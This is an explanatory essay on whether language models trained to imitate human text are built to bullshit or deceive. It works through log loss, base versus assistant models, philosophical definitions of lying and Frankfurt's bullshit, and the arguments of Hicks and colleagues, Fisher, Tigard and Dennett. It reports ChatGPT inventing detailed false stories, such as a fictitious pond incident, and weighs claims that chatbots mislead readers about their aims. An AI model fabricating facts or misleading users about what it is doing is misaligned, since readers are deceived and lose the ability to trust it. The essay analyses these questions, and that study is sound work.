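# Is a Language Model Trained Only to Imitate Human Text Designed to Deceive or Bullshit?

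## What imitation training is, and what lying, deceiving and bullshitting are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn language from a single task, which is predicting the next piece of a text that a person wrote. Critics say that a program built this way is built to sound right rather than to be right, which makes it a bullshitter, or even a deceiver, by design. Others reply that the program only predicts, that nobody is speaking when it produces a sentence, or that its false statements show only that it does its task imperfectly.

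The quarrel is partly about how the training works and partly about what counts as a lie, a deception or bullshit.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, numbered chunks of text that may be whole words or parts of words. For example, a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

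Next-token prediction is the training that tunes those probabilities. A computer goes through an enormous body of human text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to mark the text as true or false, because the text itself supplies the token the model is trained to predict.

The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty, the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.9 pays 0.11 nats. At 0.5 it pays 0.69, at 0.01 it pays 4.6, and at zero the penalty is infinite. Confident misses are therefore very expensive. Averaged over text *x* drawn from a distribution *p*, the loss of a model *q* is

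L(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*),

and lowering it, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains, brings the model's probabilities closer to the ones in the training data.

It makes little difference whether *x* stands for a token or a whole document. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the document's log loss is the sum of the token losses. A model that predicts every next token well therefore also models whole documents well. For this reason, and because human speakers also produce one word at a time, Kalai and colleagues give little weight to the remark that a language model is "just autocomplete".

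Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have continued "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the correct answer, in 70% of texts and with "Sydney" in 30%. If the model gives Canberra the probability *q* and Sydney the rest, its average loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest when 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.7.

| Probability for Canberra | Probability for Sydney | Average loss (nats) |
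|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | infinite |

The row with 0.99 has more than double the loss of the row that matches the human error rate, and a higher loss than an even split. Its loss is so high because the writers of three in ten texts put Sydney. A geography teacher would still prefer it to the three rows above it.

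A trained model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure turns them into text. The usual procedure is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. In the example, sampling produces "Sydney" three times in ten. If the program instead takes the most likely token every time, it never produces "Sydney". A setting called temperature gives results between these two. At a temperature of one half, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the probability of "Sydney" to about 16%.

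So the same trained model gives the wrong capital 30% of the time or never, depending on a setting that someone chooses after training. The likeliest-token rule picks the most common answer, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the writers had put Sydney, the rule would produce "Sydney" every time. Strictly speaking, the rule also departs from imitation, since human writers sometimes get the capital wrong.

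### Base models and assistants

A model that has had only this training is a base model. Some developers publish their base models for others to study and build on, but the products that most people use have had a second round of training. Kalai and colleagues describe the two stages as pretraining, which produces the base model, and post-training, which refines it. Post-training uses worked examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, or automatic rewards, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a post-trained assistant answers, while a base model may either answer or add a second quiz question, because both often follow such a question in human writing.

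The chatbots that people argue about are assistants, and none of them is a pure imitator. The complaint that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" describes the first stage of its training, called pretraining. Later, reinforcement learning uses rewards to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that pretraining loss measures the raw model and does not depend on the later reinforcement learning.

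The second stage can change a model a great deal. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models that had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On a measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

The base model still matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the many later techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is the number *e* raised to the average log loss. For the Canberra example, the best possible perplexity is about 1.84, which is slightly less uncertainty than an even choice between two words.

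By this measure, prediction is improving quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its base models to show that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured this on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data, so the figures are poor evidence of how closely the models match people writing about capital cities.

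A question about a model "trained only to imitate" is therefore about a base model. Using evidence from finished chatbots to answer it requires some care, because a falsehood in a chatbot's answer may come from either imitation training or the training that follows it.

### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from a traditional definition with four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

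On the traditional definition, a lie does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta wants to mislead his interrogators, so he tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, but the comrade really is in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has told a lie that happens to be true. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has not lied, and neither has someone who misleads by saying something they believe is true. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She had a date with Valentino the night before, but she replies, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks.

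Whether a statement is a lie depends mostly on what the speaker believes and intends. On a commonly accepted account, even making a statement requires intending the hearer to recognise the words as meant in a standard use. So when a base model produces "Sydney", the output is a lie only if the model has a belief about Australia and an intention about its reader. The probability of 0.3 is not evidence of either, because it matches how often people wrote the word. Anyone who suspects a lie has to find the belief somewhere else in the model.

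Several philosophers drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying, because of cases like the student who denies cheating to a dean who the student knows is already sure of the student's guilt. Roy Sorensen reduces lying to asserting what one does not believe. Read literally, this definition is awkward to apply to machines. A machine with no beliefs never believes what it says, so whether it lies would depend entirely on whether it asserts anything.

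D. L. Smith's book *Why We Lie* proposes a more radical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the objections to the traditional view. It defines lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. A function is what a thing is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do, and a device can have one without having a mind. Of all these definitions, Smith's most easily allows for a machine that lies by design. One drawback is that it doesn't require a statement, so it counts silent concealment as lying. It is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because the fact that a device gives a false answer three times in ten doesn't show that giving false answers is its function.

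On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it doesn't deceive anyone. People can also deceive without words. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday, and an unmarried person can deceive others by wearing a wedding ring.

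The dictionary definition of "deceive" is broader and covers anything that causes a false belief. By that standard, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives the people who see it, and a sampled "Sydney" deceives any reader who trusts it. Some philosophers accept that deception can be inadvertent, but many others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and call the rest misleading. Much of the argument over whether language models deceive people is a disagreement about this definition, which experiments on models can't settle.

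In one case that falls between the two camps, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, yet he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson's revised definition counts this as deception, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe what he gets the other person to believe. The case is already close to bullshit, since Michael intends to produce a belief and has no view on whether it is true.

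### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) gave "bullshit" its technical sense in *On bullshit*, and nearly everyone who applies the word to language models starts from that essay. In one of its examples, Ludwig Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal told him, after having her tonsils out, that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know how such a dog feels.

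Frankfurt grants that Wittgenstein's reaction is absurd, if it happened at all, and asks what could have provoked it. On his reading, Wittgenstein was offended because Pascal offered what looked like a description of her feeling without caring whether it was accurate. Frankfurt considers this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad, and she had not tried to describe the feeling accurately and chosen the wrong word.

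Later in the essay he adds another condition, that the bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to". Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. The liar hides that he is trying to lead the hearer away from it, while the bullshitter hides that he has no central interest in whether his statements are true and that he chooses them to serve some other purpose.

Frankfurt's discussion of the "bull session" shows why he makes concealment a condition of bullshit. In a bull session people try out opinions on religion, politics or sex, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. Their talk is only loosely tied to the truth, but they don't pretend otherwise, so Frankfurt does not count it as bullshit. But his own leading example fits this condition badly, because it is hard to believe that Pascal was hiding anything from Wittgenstein about her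 knowledge of dogs. Later writers have responded by splitting the concept into soft bullshit, which is indifference to the truth without an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and hard bullshit, which includes that intention.

Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing; what is wrong with it is how it was made. So if a base model's output is bullshit, the correct answer "Canberra", which it outputs seven times in ten, is bullshit too, along with the "Sydney" it outputs the other three times. Counting errors therefore cannot show that a model's output is bullshit, and the output could still be bullshit if the model stopped making errors.

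Frankfurt also thinks that a liar respects the truth more than a bullshitter does. A liar must at least believe he knows the truth, and he fits his lie around it. A bullshitter doesn't have this constraint and will make up the surrounding facts too if he needs them, so Frankfurt calls bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying. He adds that people cannot avoid bullshitting when circumstances require them to talk about things they don't understand, as politicians must and citizens often feel they should.

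All of this assumes a person with purposes. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted Frankfurt's passage on misrepresentation in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (June 2024) and described what chatbots produce as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy." A commenter objected that the models, unlike bullshitters, have no motives at all. Liberman agreed, so his description depends heavily on what "by proxy" means.

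### The ideal imitator

Base models produce false sentences for more than one reason. One way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine an ideal imitator, a model whose probabilities exactly match the distribution of human text, whatever words come before. Kalai and colleagues mention such a model as the optimal base model and add that it would need a prohibitively large amount of training data. Nobody will build one, but it is a useful standard of comparison because it does perfectly what next-token prediction trains a model to do.

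The way the loss breaks down supports the comparison. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) splits a model's average loss into two parts: the entropy of the language, or the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and the model's own error. Training can reduce only the error. In the Canberra example, the entropy is the 0.61 nats already calculated, and this is the ideal imitator's average loss.

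Suppose that a real model gives 5% to "Perth", which nobody in the example wrote, and divides the other 95% between Canberra and Sydney in the same seven-to-three ratio. The probability it gives to Perth adds 0.05 nats to its average loss, bringing it to 0.66. Better training of the same kind on the same texts would remove this error in imitation, but it would never remove Sydney, because a model that samples "Sydney" three times in ten is doing what its developers trained it to do.

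"Sydney" is much better evidence than "Perth" that these models bullshit or deceive *by design*. "Perth" is a failure to imitate, and well-designed systems also fail, so it doesn't show that the design is to blame. A model that imitated perfectly would still produce "Sydney", which is hard to explain if the falsehoods are only a shortfall in imitation.

The division is less clean than the example makes it look, partly because "human text" has to mean some particular collection of texts. Kalai and colleagues assume for their proofs that the training data contain no errors, and under that assumption a model that matches the data makes none either. A model that perfectly matches the Canberra data repeats every human mistake at the human rate. Both models follow the same training rule but learn from different texts, which people choose. A developer who trained only on good atlases would get an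 ideal imitator that never names Sydney as Australia's capital.

The other difficulty is that developers can foresee the shortfall. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining leads a model to produce some errors even when every sentence in its training data is true. A critic may fairly say that developers are responsible for a fault they could foresee in a product they went on to build. That charge can be correct even if producing falsehoods is not the model's purpose, just as tyre makers know that their tyres will wear out but do not make them for that purpose.

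## The case that an imitator is indifferent to truth by design

Language models were accused of bullshit before ChatGPT existed, and one early target, GPT-3, was close to a pure imitator. OpenAI introduced it in May 2020 as a base model with 175 billion parameters. That September, the philosopher Raphaël Millière called it "an artificial bullshit engine" in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020). He wrote that it resembled a human bullshitter because it had "no intrinsic concern for truth or falsity", though he did not accuse it of wanting to deceive or convince anyone. He granted that parts of its training text, especially Wikipedia, were mostly accurate, and that a well-chosen prompt could steer it towards the facts. But a reader still had to check each sentence, because false ones could sound just as right as true ones.

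Chirag Shah and Emily Bender (2022) argued in *Situating Search* that language models make things up because they "are not designed to express some underlying set of information". They said that the models learn to predict words in context, and that nobody designed them to do arithmetic or reason about time. On their view, a model that correctly answers a question about either has only happened to combine the relevant strings from its training text. They are right about the design, but it doesn't follow that the correct answers are luck. Training on a simple objective can produce abilities that nobody specified, and experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

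On 13 February 2023, the biologist Carl Bergstrom told Meta, OpenAI and Google that their chatbots were not hallucinating: "It's bullshitting, because that's what you designed it to do." Two months later, he and another biologist, Brandon Ogbunu, explained the reasoning in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). They wrote that when ChatGPT gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, it is working as its makers intended, by producing plausible replies and guessing where its training data run out. They accepted that bullshitting takes intent, but argued that the intent can belong to the people who build a system to impress its users without taking care over its accuracy.

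Bergstrom and his colleague Jevin West later developed the charge in a short online course, *The Bullshit Machines*. Frauenfelder (2025), in *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating — it's bullshitting*, quotes its central claim, that language models have a superhuman ability to bullshit because their designers made them to give plausible answers in an authoritative tone. Next-token prediction does train a base model to produce plausible text, but the model takes its tone from whatever it is continuing, so its continuation of a hesitant forum post is likely to be hesitant too. Developers add a steady tone of authority, or at least allow it, when they turn the model into an assistant.

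### The argument by cases

Wyatt, in *Output first*, lists seven publications from 2022 and 2023 that called language models bullshitters, and remarks that some of their authors simply claimed it. The paper that started the present debate was *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), by the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. It is the paper that Mark Liberman was discussing on Language Log, and the source of the distinction between soft and hard bullshit. Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and they have a short argument for it:

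1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to convey truths.
3. If it has intentions, its design shows what they are. Its makers built it to find a likely continuation of a text, so it aims to be convincing rather than accurate, and again it doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to whether what it says is true, and that is enough for soft bullshit.

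The attraction of the argument is that nobody has to settle whether machines have minds before using it.

Hicks and colleagues agree with the obvious reply that likely text is often true. If people are right more often than chance, true sentences will be more common than false ones, so a model that produces common sentences will also beat chance. But human bullshitters beat chance too, since some truth makes a story more convincing, and nobody takes this as a sign that they care about the truth. In the Canberra example, the model's 70% success rate comes entirely from the writers' accuracy.

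The second step seems to make a rock a bullshitter, since a rock has no intentions and so doesn't intend to convey truths. Hicks and colleagues accept that this would be absurd. They answer that a rock produces no text, and that a book may contain bullshit but did not produce it. ChatGPT produces new and meaningful sentences, and it appears to make statements of its own. Its design also makes it effective at bullshit, unlike a pen or a dictionary. A student who pads an essay with grand words from a thesaurus may produce bullshit, but that doesn't make the thesaurus a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues place ChatGPT somewhere between the pen, which writes nothing by itself, and the student, who can bullshit on his own initiative.

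This answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The argument by cases relied on ChatGPT's lack of intentions, which every mindless object shares. The answer about rocks adds a requirement, the appearance of making statements, and the conclusion now depends mostly on that requirement.

Hicks and colleagues write about ChatGPT, a post-trained assistant, but the third step of their argument describes next-token prediction, so it fits a base model, which is a pure imitator, better than it fits ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT gives more of an appearance of making statements than a base model does. If a researcher gives a base model the first half of a news article, the model returns a continuation that reads like reporting, but nobody has offered it to the researcher as an answer to anything. This is closer to Frankfurt's bull session, where everyone knows that speakers aren't committed to what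 they say, than to a politician's speech.

### The quarrel over "hallucination"

*ChatGPT is Bullshit* was partly an attempt to replace the word "hallucination," which developers use for a chatbot's false statements. OpenAI's definition, which Wyatt quotes, covers cases where a model confidently gives an untrue answer. Hicks and colleagues object that a person who hallucinates has a faulty perception, whereas a language model perceives nothing. They also object that the word makes falsehoods sound like breakdowns, when the model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

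Landes (2025) and Rogers (2025) also make the second objection. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes points out that a model picks a likely next word in the same way whether it is finishing a sentence about a pencil or naming the capital of Canada, so a wrong answer is no sign of a fault. In a lecture on the reliability of these models, Rogers adds that talk of hallucination lets companies blame temporary bugs for the way their product normally works.

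The point about process is correct, and it shows that a false output need not be a malfunction, but it doesn't show indifference. A witness who recalls one number plate correctly and another wrongly has used the same memory both times, and she may care a great deal about getting them right. Concluding that a process is indifferent to truth requires knowing what the process is for, and to establish that, Hicks and colleagues must return to the argument by cases. Their contrast with human hallucination is also less secure, because it fits best with disjunctivism, the view that seeing something and hallucinating it are fundamentally different kinds of state. Philosophers who reject disjunctivism can say that both involve much the same process.

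*On Chat AI and BS*, a column in KMWorld, accepts that the same process produces a model's true and false outputs, but keeps the term "hallucination" and proposes applying it to all of them. It compares the model to someone in a desert who sees oases all the time, and is sometimes looking at a real one.

Another candidate is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with a false recollection and no intent to deceive. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton recommends it in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, partly because it is less stigmatizing to people who really do hallucinate. Bergstrom and Ogbunu, in Undark, prefer it to "hallucination" but think it still suggests illness too strongly. Hicks and colleagues object that it implies the model fills gaps only when it goes wrong, although it produces correct answers by the same next-token prediction. Pantsar and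 Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting" as metaphors taken from the human mind that do not help anyone understand the errors. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argues that warning the public matters more than finding the most precise term.

Hicks and colleagues have a practical reason for caring about the word. If a model misperceives the world, then connecting it to good sources should fix the problem. But they report that ChatGPT improved only moderately when developers linked it to the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha, and that it often failed to phrase a problem in a form the program could accept. They think this is to be expected, because the model writes queries the way it writes everything else, by estimating what such a query would look like. However,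 the tests used 2023 systems, and clumsy queries from an early model are weak evidence about what connecting a model to sources can achieve.

The term "bullshit" has a practical drawback of its own. In this sense it covers true answers as well as false ones, so a developer who wants to count and reduce false answers needs a different word. Wyatt, following an objection by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, describes a philosopher who asks a chatbot to criticise a draft and receives a report that finds real flaws in it. The report is bullshit under the definition that Hicks and colleagues use. They accept this kind of result, since they hold that ChatGPT bullshits even when it is right, but few people would describe the report that way.

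### From the training objective to indifference

The whole case depends on the inference that a system is indifferent to truth if truth is not in its training objective. Truth is indisputably absent from a base model's objective, since the log loss counts true and false sentences equally.

If Australia had secretly moved its capital to Sydney and everyone had kept writing exactly what they write now, training would produce exactly the same model. If the capital had stayed where it is but people had written different things, training would produce a different model. Australia can affect the model only through what people write about it. In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) call the output of AI bullshit partly because a system, except in the rare case where it has sensors, has access only to what people have said about the world and cannot test any of it.

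But much of what people know is second-hand too. A pupil who learns the world's capitals from an atlas will repeat its misprints, but we wouldn't call the pupil indifferent to the truth. Unlike the model, the pupil wants the right answer and would switch to a better atlas if they found one. Nothing in the log loss corresponds to that wish. So if anything supports the charge of indifference, it is the model's lack of a preference for accurate sources, not its lack of direct access to the world.

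An objective that leaves out truth is not enough to make a statement bullshit. A court interpreter's job is to put into English whatever the witness says, including lies, and an interpreter who corrected a lie would be doing the job badly. The interpreter's objective leaves out truth as completely as the log loss does. Yet the translation is not bullshit, because everyone in court knows whose claims they are hearing. Taken literally, a definition that requires only indifference to the truth of one's utterances would make the interpreter a bullshitter.

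Hicks and colleagues conclude that the model aims to be convincing rather than accurate, but the log loss has no term for either. A base model has no audience during training and gets no reward for persuading anyone. If a model is indifferent to whatever its training objective leaves out, then a base model is as indifferent to persuasion as it is to truth. Sparrow and Flenady say that AI systems learn which claims to repeat from how people respond to them. This fairly describes training on human ratings, which comes after imitation.

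A model's training objective is also not enough to show that the finished model is indifferent to truth. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it has produced eyes that let animals see quite accurately where things are. Similarly, training that rewards only prediction might produce a model that keeps track of which statements are true, if doing so improves its predictions. Whether base models do this is an empirical question, which we can't answer from the loss function alone.

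Defenders can reply, as Sparrow and Flenady do, that tracking the truth is different from caring about it. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a well-designed system's output may follow the truth closely enough to serve as evidence. If a system has only ever reported rain when it was raining, its next report of rain is a good reason to take an umbrella. They still call the report bullshit, because no concern for the truth lies behind it.

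The reply is consistent, but it gives up the idea that bullshit is uninformative, which is part of what made the charge worth making. Landes compares two friends who say that they slept for three hours. One is known to always understate how much he sleeps, so his lie at least shows that he slept longer. The other has no idea how long he slept and picks a number that sounds low, so nobody can learn anything about his night from his answer. By that standard, a model whose answers are usually right is not bullshitting, since its answers do carry information about the world. The design argument can show that the output's purpose is not truth, but it cannot show that readers learn nothing about what is true from the output, and the usual advice to distrust whatever a chatbot produces depends on their learning little or nothing.

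### Fisher's test of whether anything checked the answer

The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024), in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, thinks that Hicks and colleagues are broadly right to compare language models with bullshitters, but that they move too quickly. Fisher grants for the sake of argument that merely lacking an attitude to the truth counts as indifference. But on the standard view, a speaker says something only by having the right intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither says anything. If a model has no intentions, it isn't saying anything either, so there is nothing said for it to be indifferent to. The second step of the argument by cases therefore defeats itself, because it infers indifference from that same lack of intentions.

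Fisher's solution is a definition that doesn't mention minds. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when someone asks it for facts and it issues a statement without first assessing whether the statement is true or false. Requests for fiction don't count, since the person asking doesn't expect reliable information. Fisher asks whether the model contains a procedure for verifying its output, rather than whether it cares. The computer scientist Alan Blackwell (2023) had applied much the same test a year earlier, arguing that ChatGPT's output is literally bullshit because no algorithm in it checks which parts are true.

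By this test, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT said it happened in the summer of 1992 at a garden party or similar event, and added details including a misstep at the water's edge, press photographers and a good-natured smile. We would expect roughly this from a predictor, because people who ask for a description of an event usually have a real event in mind, and a description usually follows. When Fisher entered the same words in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident.

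ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, but she adds that other users could still get false stories from similar requests. The better answer could also have come from further training that made a denial more likely. ChatGPT would then have given a true answer without assessing anything, which would still be bullshitting by Fisher's definition. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which happened.

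Fisher describes several guardrails that would end the bullshitting. A system could compare a draft answer with reference texts and remove or flag whatever did not fit before showing it to the user. It could recognise a factual question and pass it to a search engine or Wolfram Alpha, or copy the answer from an outside source. The answers would not have to be true, or the sources good, just as a person who sincerely believes a bad newspaper is mistaken rather than bullshitting. Fisher even imagines a model that checks its statements and releases only the false ones, which would be something like lying but not bullshit.

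Fisher disagrees with Hicks and colleagues about retrieval. They think a model with a database uses it to make its answers more convincing, while she thinks an answer the system has looked up is no longer bullshit. They agree about the pure imitator. Fisher's guardrails are all additions to the predictor, and she says plainly that unconstrained next-word generation involves no assessment of truth. Her "need not" is good news for people who build assistants, but by her definition a bare base model that answers a factual question is bullshitting.

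That verdict depends on what counts as assessing a statement. A person asked for the capital of France says "Paris" at once without checking anything, and it would be odd to call this bullshit, because what the person has learned constrains the answer. Fisher at one point describes her test in similar terms, asking whether information that would confirm or refute the statement constrains the model's output. She treats this as the same question as whether the model has a verification procedure, but the two are different. A base model has no separate checking step, but its parameters hold information that makes "Paris" far more probable than "Berlin". If the test requires only that such information constrain the output, a well-trained base model might sometimes pass.

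### Tigard and the missing motive

Daniel Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, argues that recent writers conclude too quickly that language models bullshit. In his view, the models' output may look like bullshit, but the models lack the aims that Frankfurt ascribes to bullshitters.

In a passage that Language Log reproduces, Frankfurt denies that the bullshitter speaks on random impulse. A motive guides and controls what he says, and that motive has nothing to do with how things really are. The bullshitter neglects the truth because he is pursuing something else, such as votes, admiration or a good grade. A base model is also indifferent to truth, but it has no such goal. Imitation training does not obviously supply a substitute, because the log loss does not reward any effect on readers.

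Defenders can answer with Frankfurt's later view. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, he called lack of concern with truth the defining feature of bullshit and allowed that there could be more than one kind. Hicks and colleagues rely on this, and on examples in which nobody is hiding an agenda, such as Fania Pascal's remark that she felt like a run-over dog. The examples help them less than the definition does, because a speaker with no intention to mislead still has other purposes. Pascal was trying to do something, perhaps to get some sympathy, whereas a base model may have no purposes at all.

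The other answer is to find the motive in people. Bergstrom and Ogbunu find it in the makers, and Hicks and colleagues also find it in users, such as the student who submits a generated essay without caring whether it is accurate. This answer fits well when a company sells a fluent chatbot as a source of information. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, blame the same people but call plausible, confident output that contains errors "careless speech", and they want the law to make providers reduce it. The answer fits less well when a developer trains a base model, labels it as a text predictor and publishes it for research. Nobody in that case is trying to impress a reader, although the training objective is the same as the company's.

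## The case that mimicry is built to deceive, and what "designed to" means

Hard bullshit, unlike soft bullshit, requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT may have such an intention, and they look for it in how developers make the program.

Hicks and colleagues start from the claim that ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech. They compare its training to artificial selection, in which breeders breed from the animals that show a wanted trait. Selection gives its products a purpose, much as an intention does. A greyhound's long legs, for example, are for running. Many philosophers who want to explain the mind in purely natural terms trace the aims of people and animals to selection. So if ChatGPT has anything like an intention, we should be able to identify it from the history of its selection. Hicks and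 colleagues conclude that the intention is to come across as an ordinary partner in conversation, with beliefs and an agenda. Since in many cases ChatGPT has no agenda, it misleads people about what it is doing.

A chatbot that answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital misleads its reader as much as one that answers "Sydney", because either way the reader assumes that somebody believes the answer. Better accuracy wouldn't fix this and might make it worse, since a speaker who is usually right is more convincing.

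Hicks and colleagues hold this charge less firmly than the charge of soft bullshit. They call the sense in which ChatGPT intends to deceive "perhaps not literal", and admit that it rests on controversial views about mind and meaning. As a fallback, they argue that whatever the program intends, somebody is trying to deceive the reader, such as a student who submits a generated essay.

The weak step in the argument is the move from imitating something to passing the imitation off as the original. An impressionist who does the prime minister's voice on stage deceives nobody, because the audience knows who is speaking. Someone who uses the same voice on the telephone to get past the minister's secretary is deceiving her. The two imitations may be identical, but only the caller needs someone to mistake the imitation for the real voice. To show that a language model is designed to deceive, a critic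 has to show that its design requires someone to make this kind of mistake.

### Dennett's stance and his counterfeit people

Hicks and colleagues also argue for the hidden aim using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting and explaining what a system does by treating it as rational and assigning it beliefs and desires. People take this stance towards a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues argue that assigning ChatGPT a desire to tell the truth leads to bad predictions, and that treating it as a hard bullshitter gives a better idea of when it will produce falsehoods.

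They leave out a simpler candidate, that the system "wants" to continue whatever text it has. This better predicts what a base model does. Suppose a researcher gives the model the first lines of a server's error log, or a scene in which a robot explains that it has no feelings. A system that wanted to pass for a person with beliefs would stop writing like a machine. A base model is likely to add more error messages to the log and to have the robot keep denying that it feels anything. ChatGPT fits the description of a system that wants to pass for a person only a little better. In 2023, because of its post-training, it regularly told users that it was an AI language model with no opinions of its own, which a system feigning opinions would have little reason to do.

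Dennett himself was alarmed by chatbots. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he called programs that can pass for human "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money, which destroys the trust that a society depends on. He thought few of us would be able to defend ourselves, because we tend to treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person, a tendency that is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts" (quoted in Schliesser, 2023, *Counterfeit digital persons*). He wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people or passing them along, and to require a watermark like the pattern that protects most banknotes.

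Some readers wondered whether Dennett could consistently use the word "counterfeit", since he had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer works, and with chatbots it often works. Commenters on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* answered that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. One of them added that treating something as a believer works very well for people, hardly at all for thermostats, and only up to a point for ChatGPT. Schliesser also distinguishes having beliefs from being a person, because being a person is a moral or legal status that a system doesn't acquire just because people can successfully predict what it will do.

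Dennett's comparison to counterfeit money is more useful against companies than against models. A film studio may print banknotes that look real on camera, and nobody is cheated until someone spends one. People commit both of his proposed offences, making counterfeits and passing them along, and neither offence requires the counterfeit to have an aim. If he is right, the people who build and release humanlike chatbots can be guilty of deception even if the model, like a banknote, has no aim.

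### The imitation game

In Alan Turing's imitation game, the imitator tries to fool someone. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a man and a woman who sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which is which, and the man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong. If asked how long his hair is, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would make the wrong identification as often.

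A machine built to win this game is built to cause false beliefs, but a language model trained to predict the next token has a different objective. Suppose that developers train a base model on transcripts of the game, and that one man in ten answers the question about hair in a way that gives him away. A player who wanted to win would never give such an answer. But the model's average loss on the choice between giveaway answers and other answers is lowest, at 0.33 nats, when it gives the giveaway answers a probability of exactly 10%. Cutting that probability to 1% would fool more interrogators but raise the loss to 0.47 nats. The model would also learn the woman's truthful replies, because predicting them poorly raises its loss just as predicting the man's replies poorly does.

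So a model trained on these transcripts would learn to lie about hair, but only where the men did, and with all their blunders. Training against a judge who tries to spot the machine would be different, but base models aren't trained that way.

Turing's man is not a clear case of hard bullshit either, because hard bullshit requires a false belief about what the speaker is trying to do. He deceives the interrogator about his hair so that the interrogator will mistake who is who, but the interrogator knows that one of the players is trying to mislead. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer without knowing how chatbots work is easier to mislead about the speaker's aim than Turing's interrogator is.

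### What a heart is for

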